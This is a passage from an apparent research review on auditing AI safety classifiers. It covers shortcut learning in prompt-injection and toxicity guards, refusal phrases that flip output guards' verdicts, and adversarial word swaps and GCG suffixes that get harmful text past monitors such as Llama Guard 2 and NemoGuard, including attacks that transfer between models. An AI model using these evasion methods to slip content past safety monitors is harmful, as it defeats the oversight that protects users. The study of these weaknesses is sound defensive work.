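Prompt Guard did worst on NotInject, but it also flagged most of the ordinary texts, so trigger words explain only part of its false alarms. Protect AI's detector shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, because it flagged harmless texts about three times as often when they contained them. Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject largely because it flags few injections.

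Li and Liu also plotted the attention weights in Protect AI's detector for a question it had wrongly flagged, in which a user asked whether to ignore a warning in some code. The weights were concentrated on "ignore". This suggests that attention to the word caused the false alarm but does not establish it, because a head that reads mostly from "ignore" may still write little to the residual stream, or push the score towards "safe". To establish the cause, someone would have to patch or ablate the heads and measure the score.

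Li and Liu used a behavioural test to find and reduce shortcuts in InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), a DeBERTa guard they had trained. They ran each token in its vocabulary through the guard on its own and listed those it labelled as attacks. No single token is an attack, so each one on the list indicates a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts with these tokens, added the texts to the training data, and retrained the guard from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and its detection of attacks rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing guard on the new data instead raised accuracy on NotInject to only 68.1%. A standard method for reducing shortcuts did almost as well on NotInject (86.7%) but lowered the detection of attacks by more than ten points.

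These results strongly support using methods that take little effort. A complete search over single tokens is quick, requires no theory of the model's internals, and produced a list of words specific enough to guide the retraining.

The test may overstate how well the repair worked, though, because the same language model wrote the NotInject sentences and the new training texts, apparently from the same prompt. The guard therefore trained on texts much like those in the test. PIGuard also raised the false alarm on "Password updated." in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Either the search over single tokens missed some of the words responsible, or the cause is something other than single words, such as the format of a short record. Internal analysis could help decide between these explanations.

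*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that more recent decoder guards do much better on NotInject, but their false positives still rise with the number of trigger words. IBM's Granite flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the former and 4 of the latter. The same kind of shortcut can also cause missed attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) attributes both kinds of error to shortcuts in agents trained to resist injections. These agents missed 73–86% of attacks that avoided the familiar cues and refused 25–71% of harmless content.

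### Holding out a whole dataset

A list of trigger words can only reveal shortcuts that involve words. The format, length or topic of a training text can also predict its label. A developer might collect attacks from one website and harmless texts from a company's old emails. A classifier can then separate the two by learning to recognize emails.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. It used linear probes on decoder activations, so its results do not directly apply to encoders. The main probe read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's message.

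Under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from all datasets and holds out a fifth at a time, the probe had an AUC of 0.996. The AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Fomin then trained the probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

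Part of the drop may come from pooling scores from separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But the probe also did badly within single datasets. On BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables, its AUC was 0.655, not far above chance.

Several of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any sign of the source reveals the label. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source from the model's activations was right 96.6% of the time. Accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both classes when Fomin excluded the whole dataset from training. On one that is half malicious, it dropped from 94.5% on held-out prompts to 69.1%.

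A drop like this is good evidence that a classifier depends on something specific to its training sources, but it does not show what that is. The held-out dataset may also contain a type of attack that the other datasets lack. If the classifier misses those attacks, the cause would be a gap in the training data rather than a shortcut.

To find the features responsible, Fomin re-expressed the activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained a probe on the resulting features, and checked how far each feature's weight depended on any one dataset. The SAE probe was less accurate on Llama than the plain one, but its features are easier to interpret. The measure is called retention:

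r(j) = minᵢ w(j, without dataset i) / w(j)

Here w(j) is the weight of feature j in the probe trained on all datasets. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, and leaving out a collection of emails lowers it to 0.3, while leaving out any other dataset hardly changes it. Its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, and a negative retention means its weight changes sign.

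Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. This criterion flagged 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and for Llama it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 flagged features separated malicious from harmless prompts well, so comparing how often they were active on each class would not have raised suspicion. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

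A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains injections in tool responses, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift arbitrarily between two features that carry the same information. An auditor still has to read the texts that most activate a flagged feature and judge whether it tracks the attack or the source dataset.

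Fomin also ran a causal test by removing the 14 flagged features, but the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. He concludes that other features compensate, and does not claim that the flagged ones cause the gap. This is a form of the backup problem from circuit discovery.

In another experiment, he removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 when he removed random directions. Detection rose by 21 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34 on a set of tool injections. Accuracy should have risen if the source and the attack occupied separate directions, so information about the two seems to overlap inside the model. This would explain why subtracting keywords also lowered WildGuard's recall.

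The best available comparison for an encoder comes from a developer's own unreviewed tests. *edge-guard*, by orel12, describes a small DeBERTa guard with 71 million parameters. On a random split of its data, the guard detected 99.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. When the developer held out whole sources and retrained the model each time, average detection fell to 61.7%, with a spread of 27.4 points, and detection on the hardest source fell to 16.0%. At the threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, the guard also flagged 35.1% of 433 harmless prompts that contained trigger words. The developer advises against deploying it as it is. One small model is weak evidence about encoders in general, but the pattern is the same as in Fomin's probes.

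Retention would be harder to compute for a guard whose whole encoder is fine-tuned. Fomin's probes all read the same frozen model, so feature j is the same for every probe. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so each retrained copy has somewhat different features. An auditor could freeze the finished encoder and retrain only its classification head, leaving out one dataset at a time, but the encoder would still contain whatever it had learned from the omitted dataset.

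### Refusal phrases and a causal test

Guards that check a language model's answers can have a different shortcut, which is to treat an answer with a refusal in it as safe even if harmful content follows. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found this shortcut by first counting labels in the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 answers that refuse a harmful prompt, and none of them is labelled "harmful", so a guard could learn the shortcut from this data.

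A test of nine decoder guards added a polite refusal to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three refusals flipped WildGuard's verdict to "unharmful" on 37.7% of the answers, while three neutral sentences together did so on 0.7%. The flip rate was 18.1% for the smaller Llama Guard 3 and 6.4% for the larger. For two sizes of Qwen3Guard, it was 8.9% and 6.0%. Two guards whose training data included more varied safe answers flipped about as often with refusals as with neutral sentences. A fragment of a refusal had less effect than a complete one, which suggests that WildGuard responds more to the meaning of a refusal than to any single word.

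Feng and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. They froze each guard's weights and trained an on-off switch for every attention head and MLP neuron. The training split these components into one group that had to reproduce the guard's normal answers and another, kept as small as possible, that had to reproduce the flipped verdicts. They then permanently switched off the small group, which contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

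Across the seven most affected guards, the average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The training used only refusals at the start of an answer, but flips caused by refusals in the middle or at the end also became rarer. The guards still recognised real refusals, though their average recall on these fell from 98.9% to 96.9%.

Some of this improvement may come from guards flagging more inputs overall, since a guard that flags everything never flips. The smaller Llama Guard 3 flagged more after the change, and its published scores imply that its precision on the same test set fell from about 70% to 56%. The smallest Qwen3Guard is better evidence for a specific repair. Its flip rate dropped from 8.9% to 0.4%, but its recall and precision both fell by about three points, so it was not flagging more overall.

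Internal analysis showed that a guard can lose most of the shortcut and keep most of its ability to recognise refusals, so the two do not depend entirely on the same components. The outputs alone could not have shown this. The analysis did not show how the components work together to produce the flip.

### What a circuit audit would have to show

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in training data so that they would know what to look for when tracing it through the model. They inserted actors' names into 0.3% of the film reviews in a training set, with each name appearing only in positive reviews or only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When they then put a name into reviews of the opposite kind, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

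Path patching traced the shortcut from the output back to a few attention heads in the last layers, and from these mainly to the first MLP block. The MLP block appears to retrieve information about the actor, which the late heads copy to the final position, where it pushes the score towards a label. To check this, the researchers gave the model reviews with a neutral name and patched in only the activations along this route from runs with the "bad" actor. This reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, and the rest of the effect travels by other routes.

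An audit of an encoder guard would need a similar demonstration for a shortcut that nobody planted. It would also have to deal with legitimate cues, a problem that actors' names did not raise. One way is to vary the cue and the intent separately and measure what each head adds to the logit difference. For a head suspected of reacting to "ignore previous instructions", the results might look like this:

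| Text | With the phrase | With a neutral phrase instead |
|---|---|---|
| Email that gives the agent an order | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Lecture about attacks | 2.9 | 0.1 |

In this invented example, the head adds almost the same amount in the lecture as in the email, so it responds to the phrase regardless of intent. If it added 3.0 in the email and 0.3 in the lecture, it would be using the context. Unlike GPT-2, an encoder can use context at the phrase's position even when that context comes later in the text.

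Even the first pattern would not be enough, since other heads might cancel the 2.9 in the lecture. The auditor would have to show that changing the head's output changes the classifier's verdict on the lecture, that the same head is responsible on new texts and for other trigger words, and that suppressing it does not impair the detection of real attacks. The audit would also have to give the developer information that a search over single tokens or a held-out dataset had not, such as why "Password updated." raises an alarm.

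No one appears to have published such a demonstration for an encoder guard. The closest work has other aims. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) patches and removes attention heads in toxicity classifiers to defend them against adversarial inputs, and states that no earlier mechanistic work on toxicity classification exists. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) links each biased association it studies in BERT-type encoders to an average of one to three neurons. This is encouraging for auditors concerned about identity terms, but the models were not safety classifiers, and a biased association does not necessarily cause a misclassification.

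Li and Liu's work is a good place to start because they released their training data and code. A researcher could train the same DeBERTa guard with and without the 1,000 corrective texts and compare which heads carry the effect of the word "ignore" in each version. Training runs can differ by chance, so the comparison would need several runs of each version.

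## Circuits behind adversarial failures of safety classifiers

An adversarial input, a text altered on purpose to make a model err, gives circuit analysis a well-defined fault to explain. The original and altered texts differ in a few words, but the classifier gives them opposite labels, so the cause must lie in how it processes those words. If Premise 3 is true and circuit analysis can find faults reliably, it should be able to find the cause of these errors.

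The most detailed search for these circuits in encoders is *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, in which Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the attention heads that attacks exploit in moderation filters. In one filter, switching off one of its 144 heads restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy on attacked texts. But their published figures suggest that the gain came mostly from the filter flagging fewer texts.

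### Removing one head at a time

Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder with the same architecture, on two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. The four classifiers correctly labeled 78% to 86% of the texts in test sets that were half toxic and half non-toxic.

They then attacked each classifier on 7,400 texts with a gradient-guided search that swaps words for similar ones. In one example, replacing "observations" with "terms" in an insult changed the classification from toxic to non-toxic. In the other direction, changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about the immigration system made a classifier flag a harmless text.

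The search succeeded on 68% of the Jigsaw texts with BERT and 33% with RoBERTa, and on 69% and 61% of the ToxiGen texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the attacks reduce every classifier to near-zero accuracy, but they measured accuracy only on the successful attacks, where it is near zero by construction.

To find the heads responsible, they set each head's output to zero in turn. A head is crucial if removing it lowers accuracy on 10,000 unaltered texts, and vulnerable if removing it raises accuracy on the successful attacks. The table gives the top head of each kind and the change in accuracy in percentage points (L9H5 is head 5 in layer 9).

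| Classifier | Most crucial head | Loss on unaltered texts | Most vulnerable head | Gain on attacks, one head removed | Gain on attacks, five heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | L9H5 | 5.0 | L9H5 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | L6H1 | 11.6 | L6H1 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | L11H2 | 0.6 | L9H5 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | L4H1 | 0.5 | L6H1 | 23.5 | 38.9 |

On Jigsaw, the attention head that matters most for ordinary classification is also the head whose removal undoes the most attacks. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call it a bottleneck that the attack exploits. On ToxiGen, these effects are spread over more heads.

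For each type of encoder, the most vulnerable head is the same on both datasets, which the study attributes to the architecture. But both BERT classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, as did both RoBERTa classifiers, so the head's role may come from those weights instead. That would be worse for operators, because any safety classifier fine-tuned from the same public weights could inherit the weakness.

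To check that the result did not depend on particular texts, they also ranked the heads on a random half of the attacks and removed the top head when testing on the other half. Accuracy on that second half was within one point of the original result for all four classifiers, and reached 71.6% for RoBERTa on Jigsaw. This makes it very unlikely that they picked the heads by luck. However, both halves contain about the same mix of toxic and non-toxic texts, so the check cannot show whether the gain depends on that mix.

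### Which attacks the removal corrected

Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked Jigsaw texts were toxic. The search succeeded on 5,026 texts with BERT, so at least 4,443 of those texts (88%) were originally harmless. With RoBERTa, at least 1,832 of the 2,415 successes (76%) were originally harmless. Most of the successful Jigsaw attacks therefore caused false alarms rather than helping toxic text get past the filter.

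A filter that never flags anything would classify all of these false alarms correctly. It would score at least 88% and 76% on the two attack sets, more than the classifiers scored with one head removed. A head that detects toxicity pushes scores towards "toxic", so removing it could raise accuracy in the same way, by making the model label more text "non-toxic".

The paper does not report gains separately for toxic and non-toxic texts, but its appendix contains enough to calculate them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga removed the two most vulnerable heads and measured the gain on sets of attacks in which the toxic share r ranged from 10% to 90%. If the removal corrects a share T of the attacked toxic texts and a share N of the attacked non-toxic ones, the gain should be

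gain(r) = r · T + (1 − r) · N

For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the gain was 87.06 points at a toxic share of 10% and 9.90 points at 90%:

0.1 · T + 0.9 · N = 87.06

0.9 · T + 0.1 · N = 9.90

The solution is N ≈ 97% and T ≈ 0%. The gains at 30%, 50% and 70% lie within half a point of the same line, so the estimate doesn't depend on which two values are used. The same method applied to the paper's results on unaltered texts gives the change in recall and false-positive rate. None of the figures below appear in the paper.

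| Calculated effect of removing two heads | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked toxic texts corrected | 0% | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| Attacked non-toxic texts corrected | 74% | 97% | 34% | 26% |
| Change in recall, unaltered texts (points) | −21 | −41 | −2 | +1 |
| Change in false-positive rate, unaltered texts (points) | −1 | −3 | −1 | +3 |

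On Jigsaw, removing the heads corrected almost none of the toxic texts that had evaded the filter. The gain in accuracy came from harmless comments. If all 583 toxic texts are among the successful attacks, the estimates imply an accuracy on the attack sets of 65% for BERT and 73% for RoBERTa, compared with the 66% and 73% that the paper reports.

Removing the heads also did a lot of damage that the headline figures don't show. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report a drop in accuracy of 0.6 points or less on unaltered texts, but they measured it on Jigsaw's natural mix, which is only 7.9% toxic. For RoBERTa, the drop grew from 1.67 points when 10% of the texts were toxic to 36.88 points when 90% were. Their accuracy figures imply that the RoBERTa classifier detected about 63% of ordinary toxic comments with the two heads and would detect only about 21% without them.

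Furniturewala and Zubiaga partly recognise this. They describe the two Jigsaw heads as selective detectors of toxic text, and explain that the gain shrinks when the share of toxic text is high because fewer non-toxic attacks remain to correct. They still present removing heads as a defence. An operator who wants fewer false alarms and will accept more missed abuse can raise the threshold, and the paper does not test whether removing a head gives a better trade-off than raising the threshold.

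The ToxiGen results are better evidence for Premise 3, although they look weaker in the paper. With RoBERTa, removing the two heads corrected the verdicts on 40% of the attacked toxic texts and 26% of the attacked non-toxic ones, and changed little on unattacked texts. Moving the classification threshold couldn't correct both kinds of error, because it shifts verdicts in only one direction. The two heads therefore seem to do something specific to attacked texts.

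Another possible explanation is that the search may have left many scores only just across the threshold, so almost any disturbance inside the model would send some of them back. Furniturewala and Zubiaga ranked all 144 heads, so removing most of them evidently helped less than removing the top-ranked ones. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because removing an unimportant head also disturbs the score less.

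The right control for a targeted change to a model's input or activations is a random change of the same size. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses this control in a test of Qwen3Guard, a decoder guard, on harmful requests that the guard mostly let through. Pushing the activations in the direction that separates mild wording from explicit wording raised the guard's flag rate from 26% to 91%. With a random push of the same size, the rate stayed between 26% and 28%. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies a similar control to attacks, comparing adversarial word changes in inputs to GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 with the same number of random ones.

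### Why removal misses evasion

Furniturewala and Zubiaga call their method activation patching, but they replace each head's output with zeros, which is ablation. Using zeros may explain why they found so little about evasion on Jigsaw. In this invented example, one head detects insults, and the filter flags a text if its total logit difference is above 0.

| Text | Head | All other components | Total | Total with the head removed |
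|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Insult after an attack | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Harmless comment | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Harmless comment after an attack | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Removing the head corrects the false alarm on the harmless comment, because that attack works by activating the head. It doesn't help with the insult, where the attack has already silenced the head. Ablation would therefore identify the head as the cause of the false alarm but not of the evasion, although it is responsible for both.

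Patching between the two versions of the insult would reveal it. If the auditor restores the head's original value of 3.0 in the altered insult, the total returns to 2.0 and the filter flags the text again. It is unknown whether the Jigsaw heads behave like this, but someone could test it with the attacks Furniturewala and Zubiaga already generated.

### Head removal and retraining

Removing a head needs no training, so it would be an easy repair if it worked. Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared it with two kinds of retraining. In adversarial training, they shifted the word vectors in the direction that increases the classifier's error. In data augmentation, they added one correctly labeled attacked text for every three ordinary texts. The table gives accuracy on Jigsaw. Its last row is a filter that flags nothing, with accuracy calculated from the class counts.

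| Method | BERT, natural mix | BERT, attacks | RoBERTa, natural mix | RoBERTa, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Two heads removed | 94.7% | 66.0% | 93.9% | 73.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0% | 42.7% | 94.9% | 69.0% |
| Data augmentation | 88.7% | 65.8% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| Flag nothing | 92.1% | at least 88.4% | 92.1% | at least 75.9% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that removing heads matches or beats retraining on Jigsaw. But a filter that flags nothing scores higher than every method on the attacked texts and higher than augmentation on ordinary texts, so the comparison can't establish which defence is best. A useful comparison would report recall on attacked toxic texts at a fixed false-positive rate.

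On ToxiGen, where the classes are more balanced, retraining worked better than head removal. Augmentation reached 45.3% on the attacks with BERT and 58.9% with RoBERTa, compared with 35.0% and 38.7% for adversarial training and 29.1% and 29.8% for head removal. Augmentation also slightly raised accuracy on ordinary texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the reversal to the classifiers' internal structure, arguing that head removal suits a bottleneck and augmentation suits a distributed circuit. The difference in class balance is a simpler explanation, and their comparison can't distinguish between the two.

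They also report that adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw, where the BERT classifier's accuracy on the attacks fell from 42.7% after the third pass through the data to 10.9% after the fourth. They believe that the bottleneck heads dominate the gradients and make the classifier rely too much on those heads. If they are right, removing the heads before training should make it stable, but they don't report that experiment.

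Other researchers have had more success with adversarial training. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) perturbed the activations in an encoder's last layer instead of its input. They chose the last layer because perturbations there move the activations furthest from their usual range and the gradient has to pass through only one layer. The method took about a quarter to a third of the computing time of ordinary adversarial training. A safety filter trained this way identified 97–100% of harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same across their tasks.

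Bespalov and colleagues (2023) attacked toxicity filters only by making toxic text look benign, the direction that matters most to a moderator. Their attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time against some filters, and adversarial training improved robustness even to kinds of attack not used in training. The methods in both of these studies worked without requiring knowledge of which attention heads were vulnerable.

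Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested head removal on attacks that the search had found against the original classifiers. An attacker with the repaired weights can run the search again and try to exploit the 143 heads that remain after one is removed. The researchers report no such second attack, so even the ToxiGen gains are an upper estimate of how much head removal would help against an attacker who adapts.

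*NeuronGuard* (2026) trains language models, rather than guards, to spread safety information over more neurons instead of concentrating it in a bottleneck. It does this by repeatedly suppressing the neurons that carry the information. The paper also reports attacks that, like the defence, find the safety neurons and remove them in rounds. In another adaptive test, the attacker trained small networks to find neurons that linear methods overlook, and only 5% of attacks succeeded. For an encoder guard with a real bottleneck, spreading detection over several heads seems more promising than deleting the only head that detects anything.

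### Differences between groups

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also looked at comments that mention particular groups (20 groups in Jigsaw and 13 in ToxiGen). They removed two heads from each classifier and compared how much accuracy returned for each group. For BERT on Jigsaw, accuracy rose by 49.7 points on attacked comments that mention Black people, 57.5 on those that mention White people and 81.8 on those that mention Buddhists. On ToxiGen, the gain ranged from about 10 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans. They read this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is unequal across groups and that individual heads encode some of the inequality.

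They point out that several of the extreme values come from fewer than 30 texts. The mix of toxic and non-toxic comments about each group is a larger problem, because it affects the group's gain even if the classifier treats every group alike. On Jigsaw, removing two heads from BERT corrected about 74% of attacked non-toxic texts and none of the toxic ones. If a third of the attacked comments about a group were toxic, the gain for that group would therefore be 0.74 × 2/3, or about 49 points, which is almost exactly the gain for comments about Black people.

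The gain also measures how many attacks the repair undoes, not how easily attacks succeed. A group could have a low gain because the attacks on comments about it work through other heads. To find out which groups are more exposed, a tester would have to compare the attack's success rate between groups, separately for toxic and harmless comments.

### The same method on Llama Guard 2

Llama Guard 2 is a decoder with eight billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. It classified 69.2% of ToxiGen texts correctly. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 2,000 texts with the gradient-guided search, which succeeded on 80.5% of them. Removing one head, L1H29, raised the model's accuracy on the successful attacks from 3.3% to 40.6%, while removing the top five heads raised it to only 43.5%.

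Random guessing would score 50% on a set that contains only errors, so 40.6% means little unless the guard stays accurate on ordinary texts. The paper's abstract reports a loss of at most 0.6 points on unaltered texts, but according to the limitations section, nobody has measured that loss for Llama Guard 2. The gain may come from a weakness in the head or from general damage to the guard.

None of the ten most vulnerable heads are among the ten most crucial ones. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe the two circuits as fully decoupled, with ordinary detection in layers 7 to 14 and the weakness in layers 0 and 1. However, four of the ten vulnerable heads are in layers 12 to 14, and removing one of those raised accuracy by 28.8 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also suggest, based on BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2, that the vulnerable head is closer to the input in larger models. But BERT and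 RoBERTa have the same number of layers and are almost the same size, so scale can't explain why the head's position differs between them.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report one result separately for toxic texts. They ran the attacks that had succeeded on their encoders through Llama Guard 2. On ToxiGen, only 8–15% of these attacks also worked on the larger model, a rate they call negligible. Among toxic texts, however, the rate was 42% for attacks on BERT and 31% for attacks on RoBERTa. Someone trying to get toxic text past Llama Guard 2 could therefore prepare it on a free encoder with a fair chance of success.

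### Adversarial suffixes

Some attacks append a string of tokens to a prompt without changing its wording. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at ICML in 2026, examines suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used gradient-guided search. The researchers patched activations in four BERT-family classifiers and found a circuit with the same two stages in each.

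The circuit begins at the suffix positions in the early MLP blocks, where the activations carry the misleading signal, which the researchers call a payload. Attention then moves this signal to the rest of the text. Patching suggests that the signal moves through the key vectors at the suffix positions, so the suffix seems to change its own keys, which changes how other positions attend to it.

The second stage would look different in a decoder, where tokens before a suffix cannot attend to it. In an encoder, the suffix can change how the model represents the harmful request, and the classification token at the start of the text can also attend to the suffix.

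Image models show a similar progression. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the effects of an attack are confined to a few neurons in the first three layers but spread widely in the middle layers, and that MLP blocks are affected most.

Earlier explanations of suffixes came from studies of chat models and focused on attention, as in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that suffix tokens tend to become sinks, which receive far more attention than usual from later tokens. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised the attack's success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The two-stage circuit is compatible with this, since attention still has to deliver the signal, and it adds an explanation of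 where the signal comes from, at least in encoders.

For an audit, the most important finding is that GCG attacks kept exploiting the same small set of MLP neurons, even when the researchers optimised each attack independently. A neuron here is one of the numbers in an MLP block's expanded vector, and the smaller BERT has 36,864 of them. Two suffixes with no words in common can work through the same few neurons. A company that blocks one suffix would then leave the weakness in place, just as blocking one such attack would not fix the guard that misses every attack written as an invoice.

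*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The sparse-autoencoder features most active on different suffixes overlapped three to five times more with each other than with those most active on random text.

The ICML researchers also interpreted the recurring neurons and used the interpretations to write readable texts that exploit the same features. The weakness transferred to NemoGuard, a family of safety monitors at least ten times larger than the encoders. Readable attacks are harder to detect than GCG strings, which usually look like gibberish that a simple check for improbable text can often catch. The transfer also suggests that the weakness has a common cause across models. The encoders and NemoGuard may have learned the same shortcut from similar training data.

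How much weight this deserves depends on how often the readable texts make NemoGuard miss harmful requests, compared with ordinary sentences of the same length. Any added text can dilute a harmful request, and that alone might make a guard miss a few more prompts.

### Prediction and repair

An audit is most useful if it finds a weakness before an attacker does, but both studies generated successful attacks first and then looked for the components involved.

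However, Furniturewala and Zubiaga also ranked the heads on unaltered texts, so their results show how well an auditor without any attacks could have predicted the vulnerable head. The prediction would have been right for two of the five classifiers. These were the two encoders on Jigsaw, where the same head ranked first on unaltered texts and under attack. On ToxiGen, the top head differed for both encoders, and in Llama Guard 2 the two top-ten lists had no heads in common. In the two successful cases, the head mostly produced the verdict "toxic", so removing it was bound to undo false alarms of any origin. The auditor would also not have learned from the head which words to worry about.

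*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) comes closer to the order an audit would need. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo first found the part of GPT-2 Small that completes acronyms, then automatically generated adversarial samples for that task. They needed both the part and the samples to locate the weak components, and completing acronyms is a much simpler task than judging whether a text is harmful.

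The suffix study made the most substantial prediction. GCG suffixes on small encoders revealed the neurons, while the readable texts were a different kind of attack that also worked on larger models. This is good evidence that the neurons correspond to something real, because an incorrect interpretation would be unlikely to produce working attacks on another model.

That prediction may not have required the circuit, though. Tasawong and colleagues also got harmful prompts past NemoGuard, using words they had found by counting labels in training data. If the neurons respond to the same words, counting would have found the weakness with much less effort. But the circuit analysis found a new weakness if the neurons respond to something that word counts miss, such as a tone or a text format. Running both sets of texts through the same encoder and recording the neurons' activations would show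 which is true.

The suffix circuit gives a developer more options for repair than a list of vulnerable heads does. The developer could suppress the recurring neurons, monitor them for unusual activity, or write harmful training examples that activate them. Each option needs the tests that were missing on Jigsaw: measuring recall on attacked harmful texts, measuring false alarms on ordinary texts, and running a new attack on the repaired model.

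The best repair also depends on whether the guard still represents the request as harmful when the suffix is present. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that in two Llama chat models, some harm-sensitive attention heads become inactive under attack while many others stay active. If the same is true of an encoder guard, the model still contains the information needed to classify the request correctly, and a developer could train a new classification head on the components that keep it. If the suffix erases that information throughout the model, changing the final layers cannot recover it, and the developer has to retrain the encoder.

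## How retrievers compute relevance and where that can be exploited

To explain why a retriever ranked a useless or planted document above the one that answers the query, an auditor needs a hypothesis about how the model scores documents. Researchers have mostly taken their hypotheses from BM25, a much older ranking formula that search engines still use.

### BM25 and the axioms of ranking

BM25 adds up one contribution for each word t in the query q:

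BM25(q,d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · (k + 1) · n(t,d) / (n(t,d) + k · (1 − b + b · L(d)/L̄))

Here n(t,d) is how often t occurs in document d, L(d) is the document's length, and L̄ is the average length in the collection. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word t is. Its simplest form is ln(N/N(t)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and N(t) is the number that contain t. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has an IDF of 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them has an IDF of 0.7.

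The constant k controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word shrinks, and b controls the penalty for document length. With k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes 1.00 times its IDF. Two occurrences contribute 1.38 times the IDF, three contribute 1.57 times, and the contribution never exceeds 2.2 times, however often the word occurs. In a document twice the average length, one occurrence contributes only 0.71 times the IDF.

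Information retrieval researchers express the same ideas as axioms, rules that a good ranking model should follow:

- TFC1: if two documents have the same length, the one with more occurrences of a query word should score higher.
- TFC2: each further occurrence should add less than the one before.
- LNC1: adding words unrelated to the query should not raise the score.

Each axiom suggests pairs of documents that differ in one property, as activation patching requires. MechIR, the software library by Parry and colleagues, uses such pairs to patch both bi-encoders and cross-encoders. For a given query, the user copies a document and makes one change, such as adding an extra query word at the end. The user also adds a neutral filler word to the original so that both versions are the same length. Patching then works as in a classifier, with relevance scores in place of logits, and the activations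 always come from the version that should score higher.

### Term-frequency heads in a bi-encoder

The procedure comes from *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024), which tests whether TAS-B, a bi-encoder with 6 layers of 12 heads, follows TFC1, and which heads are responsible. A bi-encoder processes the document without the query, so no head can count query words specifically. But a head can detect that a word occurs twice and make it more prominent in the document's vector, which affects the relevance score if the query contains that word.

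Chen and colleagues took about 6,800 queries from MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries and passages, and the top 100 documents for each. They added a query word to the end of every document and kept the 100 queries for which this changed the scores most. Four heads stood out (L0H9, L1H6, L2H3 and L3H8), and patching them in more than fully recovered the score. L0H9 and L1H6 mostly attend from the added word to earlier occurrences of the same word, while the two later heads seem to combine this signal with information from the rest of the document. In the last two layers, the signal moves to the classification token, from which TAS-B takes its document vector.

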